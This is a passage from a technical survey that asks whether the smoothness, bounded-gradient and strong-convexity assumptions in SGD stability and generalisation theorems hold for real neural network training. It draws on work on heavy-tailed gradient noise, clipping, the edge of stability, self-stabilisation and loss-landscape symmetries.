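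A limit on every example's gradient would also limit the variance of those gradients. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, tested this by moving the weights of untrained language models in random directions. The part of the variance that depends on the distance moved grew roughly as that distance to the power 0.98 in a model with 100 million parameters, 1.38 with 600 million and 1.49 with a billion. On the fitted curve for the largest model, the variance doubles at a distance of about 530. These exponents may differ in real training, which does not move the weights in random directions.

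### Are the gradients heavy-tailed?

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does. Researchers often describe the tail by an index, which is 2 for a Gaussian and lower for heavier tails. When the index is below 2, the usual model has infinite variance, which is impossible if a finite $L$ bounds the gradients.

*A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported heavy tails in every configuration tested and found that larger batches barely changed the tail index. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) criticises the usual estimator for assuming a family of infinite-variance distributions and estimating only how heavy the tail is. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four tail analyses to its own networks and found light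 tails throughout.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, explained much of the disagreement. They froze a network's weights, drew many batches, and compared the entries within one gradient as well as the values of a single entry across batches. For a small image network with about 62,000 weights on CIFAR-10, the entries within one gradient followed a heavy-tailed power law in 82 per cent of batches. Across batches, no single weight's entry followed a power law, and 67 per cent of the weights passed a test for Gaussian noise. Some weights have much larger gradients than others, so the entries pooled together look heavy-tailed even if the noise in each one is mild.

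This objection applies to some of the 2026 evidence on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Zhang and Lin estimated an index near 2 for the attention matrices of a 287-million-parameter transformer, but between 1.18 and 1.27 for one of the matrices in its feed-forward layers. Because they pooled the entries of each matrix, they offer the index only as a description of the pooled entries. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports an index of about 1.5 for a 70-million-parameter language model.

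There is strong evidence that gradients are very uneven across weights, but only weak evidence that the noise from drawing batches has infinite variance. Xie and colleagues tested only small image networks, so the question of infinite variance is less settled for transformers. With a finite training set and fixed weights, the variance is always finite. The theorems depend on how far the longest gradient exceeds a typical one, and even Gaussian noise, which has finite variance, has no maximum.

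### Clipping, projection and weight decay

Gradient clipping limits the length of each step by shortening any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction. This limits the push from the differing example to $2\eta C$, but the loss is as steep as before, so converting the distance between the runs into a difference in loss still needs the original $L$. Hardt and colleagues are therefore only half right when they write that any such method directly bounds the $L$ in their theorems.

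Clipping can also break the argument for convex losses, which relies on steps on a shared example never moving two runs further apart. Take the convex loss $\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + 9y^2)$, with step size 0.2 and $C = 1$, and suppose the runs are at $(10, 0)$ and $(20, 2)$. An ordinary gradient step reduces the distance between them from 10.20 to 8.16, but a clipped step increases it to 10.22. The weaker bound for smooth losses, that a step multiplies the distance by at most $1 + \eta\beta$, still holds with clipping, because shortening two vectors to the same maximum length never increases the difference between them.

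The effect of replacing one example also depends on whether the algorithm clips each example's gradient or only the batch average. With per-example clipping and a batch of $m$ examples, replacing one example changes the average by at most $2C/m$. If the algorithm clips only the average, one very large gradient can determine the average's direction, and replacing that example can change the clipped average by as much as $2C$. Training runs for large language models usually clip only the average.

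Per-example clipping can reverse the direction of a training step. Suppose nine examples have gradient 1 and one has gradient $-20$. Their average is $-1.1$, but after clipping each gradient to magnitude 1, the average is $+0.8$. A theorem about clipped SGD is therefore about a different algorithm from plain SGD, with different final weights. Some of the computed certificates covered later rely on clipping despite this difference.

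Some methods also change the threshold during training, so no single $C$ applies to the whole run. *ZClip* (2025) sets the threshold from the recent mean and variance of the gradient norm, so that it follows the normal level of the gradients and clips only abnormal spikes.

Projecting the weights back into a ball after every step limits both the steepness of the loss and the length of the steps, but the limit may be very large. In a three-homogeneous network, the gradient of the output grows with the square of the radius. Hardt and colleagues' argument gives a ball of radius 14 for a penalty of $\mu = 0.01$. That ball allows gradients about 200 times as long as a ball of radius 1 does, which makes a bound proportional to $L^2$ about 40,000 times as large. Projection also rules out any good solution outside the ball, and standard training of deep networks doesn't use it.

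Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, sets no hard limit on them. In layers followed by normalisation it can even lengthen the gradients. The gradient there is perpendicular to the weights, because changing their length has no effect on the output. By Pythagoras, each step of size $\eta$ then adds $\eta^2\|g\|^2$ to the squared length of the weights, while decay at rate $\lambda$ removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. The two balance when

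$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}.$$

Most training schedules reduce $\eta$ towards the end. Cutting it to a hundredth of its peak raises this ratio tenfold, although the actual ratio lags behind. Defazio attributes the late rise in gradient norm to this, and largely removed the rise by reducing the decay rate along with the step size.

### Bounds that use only the direction of the weights

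Ma and colleagues instead need a bounded gradient only on the unit sphere. They study binary classification, where the sign of the network's output decides the class. Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network doesn't change this sign, so they track only the direction $v = w/\|w\|$ and measure both the training loss and the expected loss at $v$.

Their loss is $\max(0, -y\,\Phi(w; x))$, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or $-1$. It is homogeneous like the network, so its gradient at $w$ is $\|w\|^{H-1}$ times its gradient at $v$. Dividing by $\|w\|$ turns movement of the weights into movement of their direction, and the step size that matters on the sphere is

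$$\tilde\eta = \eta\,\|w\|^{H-2}.$$

The proof sets $\tilde\eta$ proportional to $1/t$ and applies the burn-in argument on the sphere. Under this loss the weights $w$ shrink, and their expected squared length is at most $1/(t+1)$. For $H = 3$ the actual step size is $\tilde\eta/\|w\|$, so it can decay as slowly as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

The slower decay therefore depends on shrinking weights. If the weights of a three-homogeneous network grew tenfold, the step on the sphere would be ten times larger than $\eta$. Ma and colleagues note that the weights grew roughly as $\log T$ in an earlier analysis with a different loss, and that the step on the sphere is hard to derive in that setting.

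The theorem has other conditions. The labels must be noisy, so that even the best classifier has an expected loss $\ell^* > 0$ on the sphere. The training loss must also stay above $\ell^*/2$ throughout the run. This excludes a network that memorises its noisy labels, whose generalisation gap, as they prove, is at least $\ell^*/2$. Finally, the loss on the sphere must be at most some $\ell_{\max}$ and approximately smooth, meaning that its gradient stays close to that of a $\beta$-smooth function. This allows for ReLU. If the loss is exactly smooth, and with the smallest steps that the theorem covers, the bound is

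$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)\left(\frac{8L^2}{H\ell^*}\right)^{\frac{1}{m+1}} \frac{T^{\frac{m}{m+1}}}{n}, \qquad m = \frac{4}{\ell^*}\left(\ell_{\max} + \frac{\beta}{H}\right).$$

Ma and colleagues give an example loss with $H = 3$, $\ell^* = 1$, $\ell_{\max} \approx 2.8$, $L \approx 8.5$ and $\beta \approx 17$, which makes $m$ about 34. With $n = 50{,}000$ examples, the bound is 0.88 after one pass over the data and 8.2 after ten, which is vacuous. The theorem allows more than one pass as $n$ grows, but the number of passes must grow more slowly than $n^{1/m}$, which is only 1.4 here.

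They also prove a version with no separate limit on the gradient, which still assumes a bounded loss and requires exact smoothness. In the version above, the gradient limit has little effect on the bound, since raising $L$ a hundredfold multiplies it by only 1.3. The bound stays close to $T/n$ because the exponent $m/(m+1)$, which rises with the curvature constant $\beta$, is 0.97 in this example.

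## Is the curvature of the loss bounded, and does it change slowly?

The curvature constant $\beta$ weakens these bounds more than any other constant. No single $\beta$ bounds the curvature over all of weight space, so the useful quantity is the curvature along the path that training takes. Methods that replace the loss with a quadratic around some point also need the curvature to change slowly as the weights move away from that point.

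### Kinks

ReLU networks are not smooth even when their weights are small, because of the kink that Katende analysed. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several neighbouring values, has a similar kink wherever two values tie for the largest.

One can remove the formal objection by replacing the ReLU with the smooth function $\ln(1 + e^{ks})/k$, which never differs from it by more than $(\ln 2)/k$. At $k = 1{,}000$ the difference is at most 0.0007, and the curvature of the replacement is at most $k/4 = 250$. However, $\beta$ may still be very large.

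Averaging over examples also hides kinks. Suppose the loss on example $i$ is $\max(0, w - i/n)$, which has a kink at $w = i/n$. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the slope of the average loss is the fraction of kinks to the left of $w$, which is roughly $w$. For large $n$ the average is almost the same function as $w^2/2$, which has curvature 1, even though the average's second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Gradient descent on the average behaves as if the loss were smooth. The SGD stability proofs still fail, because they need a finite $\beta$ for each example's loss.

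So kinks can invalidate a proof even if we learn little about training from them. To learn more, we need measurements of curvature and a standard to compare them with.

### The threshold at 2 divided by the step size

Gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness is above $2/\eta$ on the two-weight network, and the same limit applies to any quadratic. The one-dimensional loss $F(x) = \frac{1}{2}ax^2$ with $a > 0$ has sharpness $a$ and gradient $ax$, so a step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta a$. If $a$ is above $2/\eta$, this multiplier is below $-1$, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

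On a quadratic with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian gives a separate one-dimensional problem, so the stability of the whole run depends on the sharpness. With curvatures of 25 and 1, a step size of 0.07 converges because the threshold is 28.6, which is above the sharpness of 25. A step size of 0.09 lowers the threshold to 22.2, and the multiplier along the steep direction becomes $-1.25$. After 50 steps, a displacement in that direction is about 70,000 times its original size.

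For losses that aren't quadratic, the standard tool is the descent lemma. If the curvature is at most $\ell$ along the whole step, Taylor's theorem gives

$$F(w - \eta\nabla F(w)) \le F(w) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\eta\ell}{2}\right)\|\nabla F(w)\|^2.$$

The 1 in the bracket is the progress from moving downhill, and $\eta\ell/2$ is the most that curvature can subtract from it. The two cancel at $\ell = 2/\eta$. Textbook analyses therefore first bound the curvature by $\beta$, then choose a step size below $2/\beta$, which guarantees that every step lowers the loss.

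### Sharpness rises to the threshold

In neural networks, the curvature also depends on the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They first used a step size of $2/600$, small enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold until the network reached 99 per cent training accuracy. With the squared error, the sharpness rose throughout the run, apart from a brief dip at the start. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

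With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200 and crossed it. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic analysis predicts. The oscillations were too small to affect the loss at first, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic it would have kept growing, but here it came down again. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss went on falling over the long run, with many short-lived rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

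Lowering the step size lets the sharpness rise further. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from $2/200$ to $2/300$ mid-run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and continued until it reached the new threshold.

The same pattern appeared in eleven architectures trained on the small image dataset, with and without max-pooling, and with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It appeared with smooth activations such as tanh as well as with ReLU, so kinks are not the cause. It also appeared in a transformer trained on text and in standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. The sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually fell at the end of training, because the second derivative of that loss shrinks as the classifier's predictions become more confident.

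Smaller steps can keep gradient descent stable, but training then takes many more of them. Cohen and colleagues measured this for a VGG network, a standard image classifier. They approximated training with infinitely small steps and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. A step size that stays stable throughout must therefore be below $2/2227.6$, or about 0.0009. The run needed 14.91 units of training time, meaning step size multiplied by number of steps, so stable training would take at least 16,622 steps. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.16 trained the same network in 329 steps.

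The threshold for a step size of 0.16 is 12.5. For the same network and data, the sharpness can therefore reach roughly 12 or over 2,200, depending on the step size, so no single $\beta$ describes the problem, even along the training path.

This rules out the usual guarantee of descent at any practical step size. With $\ell$ at or above $2/\eta$, the descent lemma no longer guarantees that the loss falls, and on many steps it rises. The textbook choice of step size, 1 divided by the current sharpness, restores the guarantee. But when Cohen and colleagues tried it, it did clearly worse than a fixed step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the loss often rose from one step to the next with the fixed step size.

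A weak form of the smoothness assumption holds. At the points that full-batch gradient descent visits, the sharpness stays close to $2/\eta$, a finite bound. But the step size is not small enough relative to that bound for the proof to apply, and the stability theorem for convex losses has the same requirement.

### Smoothness measured with practical optimisers

Because almost nobody trains networks with full-batch gradient descent, Tran and colleagues measured smoothness with SGD with momentum and with AdamW. SGD with momentum moves along a running sum of past gradients, and AdamW also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. They tuned the step size for each and also tested simple convex problems as a check.

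The measured ratio of gradient change to distance moved stayed finite in every experiment, but in many it was between $10^3$ and $10^6$. Even the bottom of this range is about twenty times the value at which the non-convex stability bound became vacuous in the CIFAR-10 example.

The ratio rose whenever the step size fell, including at each scheduled cut on ImageNet. With a constant step size, it typically dropped early in training, then climbed to a plateau. The edge of stability would produce this pattern, and on two small image networks the ratio closely followed the actual sharpness. Kinks may also contribute in ResNet-18, which uses ReLU, because a gradient jump of size $J$ within a step of length $d$ adds about $J/d$ to the ratio. This term grows as the steps get shorter.

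Tran and colleagues then tested the inequality that the proofs actually use. If $F$ is $\beta$-smooth,

$$F(w_{t+1}) - F(w_t) \le \langle \nabla F(w_{t+1}),\, w_{t+1} - w_t\rangle + \frac{\beta}{2}\|w_{t+1} - w_t\|^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so this inequality can guarantee that the loss falls only if the inner product is negative, meaning that the loss is still decreasing in the direction of the step when the step ends. They estimated the inner product with a fresh batch at each new point to avoid the bias from reusing the batch that produced the step.

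In the convex problems the inner product was negative on average. In almost every deep-learning experiment it was positive, so a typical step ended where the loss was rising in the direction of the step. The exception was GPT-2 on a text collection called the Pile, but the inner product became positive after the data were shuffled or a different collection was used. The paper suggests that the optimiser bounces between the walls of a narrow ravine.

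This is strong evidence against the standard proof technique but weaker evidence about curvature, because the inner product can be positive even on a perfectly smooth function. On the quadratic $\frac{1}{2}ax^2$ with $\eta a = 1.5$, each step takes $x$ to $-0.5x$. The loss falls by three quarters every time, but the inner product is positive because each step passes the minimum. The inner product turns positive once $\eta a$ exceeds 1, well before the stability threshold of 2.

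Tran and colleagues also tried a variant of training that makes progress measurable without any bound on curvature. If each proposed step $\Delta$ is multiplied by a random number $s$, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[F(w + s\Delta) - F(w)] = \mathbb{E}\,\langle \nabla F(w + s\Delta),\, \Delta\rangle.$$

In their GPT-2 runs with this random scaling, the running total of the right-hand side closely followed the running total of the loss changes.

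### Small batches, momentum and Adam

Noise from small batches lowers the stability threshold. Suppose the loss on each batch is a one-dimensional quadratic whose curvature has mean $a$ and variance $\sigma^2/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. One step multiplies the expected squared distance from a shared minimum by

$$(1 - \eta a)^2 + \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B},$$

which is at most 1 only if

$$\eta \le \frac{2a}{a^2 + \sigma^2/B}.$$

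The largest stable step size is $2/a$ for very large batches and roughly $2aB/\sigma^2$ for small ones, where $a$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the curvature across examples and $B$ is the batch size. For small batches, the limit is therefore proportional to the batch size. If one example in a hundred has curvature 100 and the rest have none, the training objective has curvature 1, and full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a step size of 2, but SGD on single examples is stable only up to 0.02.

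This fits what Cohen and colleagues saw with SGD. The sharpness did not settle at $2/\eta$ or any other predictable value, but larger steps and smaller batches both led to lower sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano proposed in 2024 that a sharpness measured on batches hovers around $2/\eta$ instead. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, note that most of the experiments behind that proposal used plain SGD on small image datasets.

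Sharpening before the threshold doesn't seem to depend on the optimiser. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 with ten variants of SGD and momentum, each over a wide range of step sizes. They multiplied each step size by the optimiser's total response to a constant gradient, which is ten for ordinary momentum with parameter 0.9. On this scale, the sharpness curves of all ten optimisers nearly coincided until each reached its own threshold. The rise in sharpness therefore reflects the network and the data until it reaches a threshold set by the optimiser.

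Lee and Lee also report that the sharpness fell at low step sizes, and conclude that progressive sharpening is not universal. The fall is partly explained by how little training time these runs covered. At their smallest step size, $10^{-7}$, 200,000 steps amount to 0.02 units of training time, compared with the 14.91 that the VGG network needed. They too found that the sharpness first fell and then rose within a single run, so a run that ends early shows only the fall.

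For Adam, on which AdamW is based, the threshold applies to a rescaled curvature. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), full-batch Adam settles where

$$\lambda_{\max}\!\left(P^{-1/2}\,\nabla^2 F\,P^{-1/2}\right) = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1 + m}{1 - m}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, $m$ is the momentum parameter, and the diagonal matrix $P$ holds the recent gradient size of each weight. At the common setting $m = 0.9$, the right-hand side is $38/\eta$. The threshold does not directly limit the ordinary sharpness, which can keep rising during training. This is a problem for the stability theorems because their $\beta$ refers to the ordinary Hessian.

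Whether large language models train at the edge of stability depends on the test used. Cai and colleagues trained models of up to 787 million parameters with AdamW. At saved points during training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic, compensated for its negative curvature, and simulated further training at different step sizes. In their main illustration, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size but diverged at 1.2 times, so the run was close to the stability threshold. This was common, except once the step size had decayed far enough or when the batch was too small.

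Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They varied both step size and batch size and found that small-batch training sits at an edge set by noise, like the threshold $2aB/\sigma^2$. They conclude that most language-model training is at the edge whatever the batch size. The two groups used different curvature matrices and different probes, so the small-batch case is unresolved.

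### Letting the curvature grow with the gradient

If curvature isn't bounded by a constant, perhaps it is bounded by something that varies. The most popular proposal is $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness:

$$\|\nabla^2 F(w)\| \le L_0 + L_1\|\nabla F(w)\|.$$

The condition allows the curvature to grow without limit as long as the gradient grows with it. For example, $w^4$ has unbounded curvature $12w^2$, but its slope has size $4|w|^3$, so it satisfies the condition with $L_0 = 12$ and $L_1 = 3$. *Beyond Uniform Smoothness* (2023) uses a version stated in terms of gradients, which doesn't require the Hessian to exist everywhere.

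Zhang, He, Sra and Jadbabaie introduced the $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness condition in 2020, with convergence proofs and evidence that deep learning satisfies it. Many later proofs therefore rely on it. But Cooper (2024), in *An empirical study of the $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness condition*, tested feed-forward networks with at least two layers, using squared error and cross-entropy, and the results suggest that these networks don't satisfy the condition.

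This bound can fail, as it does for the two-weight network from the first section. The gradient is zero along that network's curve of minima, so $L_0$ alone would have to bound the sharpness, which has no upper limit there. The same thing happens in any network where scaling up one layer and scaling down the next can leave the output unchanged.

The condition is easier to satisfy along a single training path, since any finite run satisfies it with some constants. But it helps little near the end of training. The gradient vanishes as the squared error approaches zero, while in Cohen and colleagues' small-step run the sharpness was still rising. $L_0$ must then be about as large as the final sharpness, much as $\beta$ would have to be.

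The condition also doesn't repair the argument for descent. Cohen and colleagues point out that the original convergence theorem implies that the loss falls at every step, which doesn't happen at the edge of stability. Tran and colleagues note that proofs under $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness still rely on the same kind of inner product, which has the wrong sign in most of their deep-learning runs.

### The third derivative

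To derive the limit that a Lipschitz Hessian puts on the error of a quadratic approximation, let $H(w)$ be the Hessian of $F$, and let $d$ be a displacement from $w$. The exact gradient at $w + d$ differs from the gradient of the quadratic approximation by

$$\int_0^1 \big(H(w + sd) - H(w)\big)\,d\;ds.$$

If the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant $\rho$, the difference inside the integral is at most $\rho s\|d\|$, so the gradient error is at most $\frac{1}{2}\rho\|d\|^2$. Integrating once more along the path from $w$ to $w + d$ bounds the error in the loss itself by

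$$\frac{\rho}{6}\|d\|^3.$$

In a direction with curvature $a$, the quadratic term is $\frac{1}{2}a\|d\|^2$, and the error bound exceeds it beyond a distance of $3a/\rho$. At the minimum $(1, 1)$ of the two-weight network, the sharpness is 2, and $\rho$ is 6 on the disc of radius 2. The bound therefore guarantees a good approximation only well within a distance of 1. At the origin, which is 1.41 from the minimum, the approximation predicts a loss of 2, but the true loss is 0.5.

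For gradient descent at the edge of stability, this error is useful. On an exact quadratic the oscillations would grow forever, so higher-order terms must stop them. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that the third derivative can do this.

Suppose the weights swing back and forth across a valley, at distance $x$ from its floor. If the sharpness is $\lambda$, the swings keep them about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$ above the floor. Moving along the valley to a place where it is less curved would lower this height. The gradient contains exactly this pull. If the top eigenvalue is unique and $u$ is its eigenvector, the gradient of the sharpness is the third derivative of the loss taken twice along $u$:

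$$\nabla\lambda = \nabla^3 F(u, u).$$

The cubic term of the Taylor expansion then adds $\frac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla\lambda$ to the gradient of the loss, so a gradient descent step moves the weights towards lower sharpness.

Write $y = \lambda - 2/\eta$ for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the threshold, and let $\alpha = -\nabla F\cdot\nabla\lambda$ be the rate of progressive sharpening. Damian and colleagues' simplified equations are

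$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla\lambda\|^2 x_t^2\right).$$

While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises at rate $\alpha$. Once it passes the threshold, $y$ is positive and the swings in $x$ grow. When $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha}/\|\nabla\lambda\|$, the sharpness starts to fall, and it keeps falling until $y$ is negative and the swings shrink. The cycle then repeats. Averaged over these cycles, gradient descent acts as if it were minimising the loss subject to the constraint that the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$.

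The two-weight network goes through a single cycle of this kind. With step size 0.1, the threshold is 20. Training starts at about $(4.576, 0.240)$, where $ab = 1.1$ and $a^2 + b^2 = 21$. The error $ab - 1$ changes sign at every step and at first grows by about 10 per cent a step, as the quadratic approximation predicts. By step 27 the loss has risen from 0.005 to 0.26, but the swings have also moved the weights along the valley, and $a^2 + b^2$ has just dropped below 20. The swings then shrink, and the run converges to a minimum with a sharpness of about 18.9. The quadratic approximation instead predicts that the size of $ab - 1$ would exceed 1,000 by step 100. The cycle doesn't repeat because the loss is zero all along the valley floor, so there is no gradient there to increase the sharpness again.

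The sharpness changes at a rate $\|\nabla\lambda\|$ of at most $\rho$, so the swings must reach at least $\sqrt{2\alpha}/\rho$ before the sharpness begins to fall. If $\rho$ were zero, they would never come under control. Training at the edge of stability is compatible with a Lipschitz Hessian, but the Hessian has to change noticeably over a single swing. A proof that treats the curvature as constant over that distance leaves out the mechanism that keeps training from diverging.

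Damian and colleagues confirmed their predictions on standard networks and proved them under conditions that include having only one eigenvalue near the threshold. Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rise to about $2/\eta$ and level off there, so this condition eventually fails in long runs. Damian and colleagues leave open the case of several unstable directions.

### Convergence proofs at the threshold

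Classical convergence proofs require the sharpness to be below $2/\eta$. More recent proofs show convergence when the sharpness starts above $2/\eta$, but only for very simple losses or very close to a minimum.

Several of them study losses of the form $l(ab)$, a function of the product of two weights. Liang and Montúfar cover the squared error. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, covers any $l$ that has a minimum with positive curvature at which

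$$3\,(l''')^2 - l''''\,l'' > 0.$$

A large third derivative helps to satisfy this condition. So does a negative fourth derivative, which means the curvature is greatest near the minimum and falls off on both sides. If the sharpness starts slightly above $2/\eta$ and the step size is small enough, the product $ab$ first settles into alternating between two values, one on each side of the minimum. Meanwhile $a^2 + b^2$ slowly falls until the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, and then the run converges.

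Cross-entropy with two classes satisfies Gan's condition whenever the labels are mixed enough for the minimum to be finite. If $q$ is the value of $l''$ at the minimum, the left-hand side of the condition is $q^2(2 - 6q)$, which is positive because $q$ is at most $1/4$. When 80 per cent of the labels are 1, Gan's result gives a final sharpness of about $2/\eta - 0.074\eta$, or 19.99 at a step size of 0.1. This is much closer to the threshold of 20 than the 18.9 of the squared-error run, and closer to what Cohen and colleagues saw in real networks.

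Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extends the idea to networks of any size whose minima form a continuous surface. The proof splits the motion into oscillations across the surface and a drift along it towards lower sharpness. A certain combination of third and fourth derivatives must be positive to keep the oscillations finite. The theorem also requires the Hessian to have a unique top eigenvalue and no flat directions except those along the surface. Under these conditions, gradient descent converges from any starting point close enough to a minimum whose sharpness is exactly $2/\eta$.

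The theorem gives no threshold for "close enough", and it requires four continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. It restricts the signs of the higher derivatives instead of limiting their size. Gan reports evidence that practical networks satisfy this sign condition but doesn't explain why, and the cause of progressive sharpening is also unknown.

### How far does a quadratic approximation reach?

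The third derivative matters even over a single oscillation, but a quadratic could still describe the overall course of training. Meterez and colleagues tested this on a 150-million-parameter language model trained on 3 billion tokens. At every tenth of the run, they saved the weights, replaced the loss with a local approximation around them, and continued training on the approximation for another tenth. They then evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss.

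The table compares two approximations. The linearised model treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights but keeps the true cross-entropy. The quadratic model also replaces the cross-entropy with a quadratic. Each entry is the percentage of the whole training run for which the approximation predicted the fall in the loss to within 10 per cent. The maximum possible entry is also 10 per cent.

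| Batch size (sequences) | Approximation | From 30% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Linearised | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

The quadratic model fails almost immediately early in training, but late in training it stays accurate for 8.4 per cent of the run, or about 3,800 steps at a batch size of 64. It lasts longer late in training partly because the schedule had cut the step size to a tenth of its peak, so the weights moved less and any local approximation would have lasted longer. The linearised model usually lasts longer than the quadratic one, so some of the change in curvature comes from the cross-entropy and not from the network.

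These results only partly support the claim that the curvature changes slowly. Meterez and colleagues' quadratic model uses the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the full Hessian, which leaves out the term that comes from the network's own second derivatives. The Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative eigenvalues, so the model is always convex.

Cai and colleagues kept the full Hessian and found some negative curvature throughout their language-model runs. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-\nu$, each step on the quadratic approximation multiplies the distance from its stationary point by $1 + \eta\nu$. The approximation therefore diverges at any step size, though later with smaller steps, whereas the real runs stayed stable.

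## Is the training objective strongly convex, at least near the solution?

Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout their language-model runs, so the training objective was not strongly convex at the points they examined. Strong convexity also rules out flat directions. The training objectives of deep networks fail to be strongly convex for several independent reasons, most of which apply at the minimum as well as far from it.

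### Symmetries

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 200 units has $200!$ possible orderings. The fully connected network in Cohen and colleagues' experiments had two such layers, so a solution in which all the units differ has about $10^{750}$ copies with exactly the same loss.

If the training objective were convex, the average of all these copies would have a loss no higher than theirs. But the averaged network has identical weights for every unit in a layer, so each layer is equivalent to a single unit. Convexity would therefore mean that 200 units per layer could fit the training data no better than one unit per layer.

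This argument doesn't rule out the objective being strongly convex near each copy, and some small networks have isolated minima. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a one-layer ReLU network that learns to imitate another network of the same kind. If both have $k$ hidden units, there are exactly $k!$ global minima, all isolated, but there are infinitely many if the learner has more units than its target.

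One spare unit in each layer is enough to join separate minima into a single connected set of zero loss, according to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021). The path between minima first sets the spare unit's incoming weights equal to those of a working unit, then gradually transfers the working unit's outgoing weights to the spare. Their combined contribution stays constant, so the loss stays at zero. The old unit is now the spare, and repeating the process can put the units in any order.

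ReLU networks have flat directions even without spare units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights $u$ by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights $v$ by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this to build an infinite set of equivalent weights from any one setting, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) states the symmetry unit by unit for a broad class of ReLU networks, including those with skip connections. Since the loss is constant as $\alpha$ varies, differentiating twice gives the curvature along the direction $(u, -v)$, up to a positive scale factor:

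$$(u, -v)^\top\, \nabla^2 F\, (u, -v) = -2\, u \cdot \nabla_u F.$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so this direction is flat, and each active hidden unit contributes one such direction. If enlarging $u$ slightly raises the loss, then $u \cdot \nabla_u F$ becomes positive along the way and the curvature in this direction becomes negative. Points of negative curvature therefore lie arbitrarily close to the minimum, whether or not the network fits its data perfectly. In the two-weight network, for example, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of $-0.21$ at $(1.1, 1.1)$.

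### More weights than constraints

Flat directions also arise from counting. Suppose a network with $m$ weights has one output $\phi_i(w)$ for each of $n$ training examples, and we train it with the squared error $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(\phi_i - y_i)^2$. The Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla \phi_i \nabla \phi_i^\top + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\phi_i - y_i)\,\nabla^2 \phi_i.$$

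The first sum is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the second depends on the errors. If the network fits every example, the second sum vanishes and the Hessian equals the first. Each of the first sum's $n$ terms has rank one, so the Hessian has rank at most $n$ and at least $m - n$ zero eigenvalues.

Each output for each training example counts as a constraint. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with more than 656,000 weights on 5,000 images with ten outputs each, so it had 50,000 constraints. At a perfect fit, at least 92 per cent of the Hessian's eigenvalues would be exactly zero.

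Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for smooth activations, after an arbitrarily small change to the data if necessary, the perfect fits form a smooth surface of dimension $m - n$. At each point on this surface, the Hessian has exactly $n$ positive eigenvalues and $m - n$ zeros.

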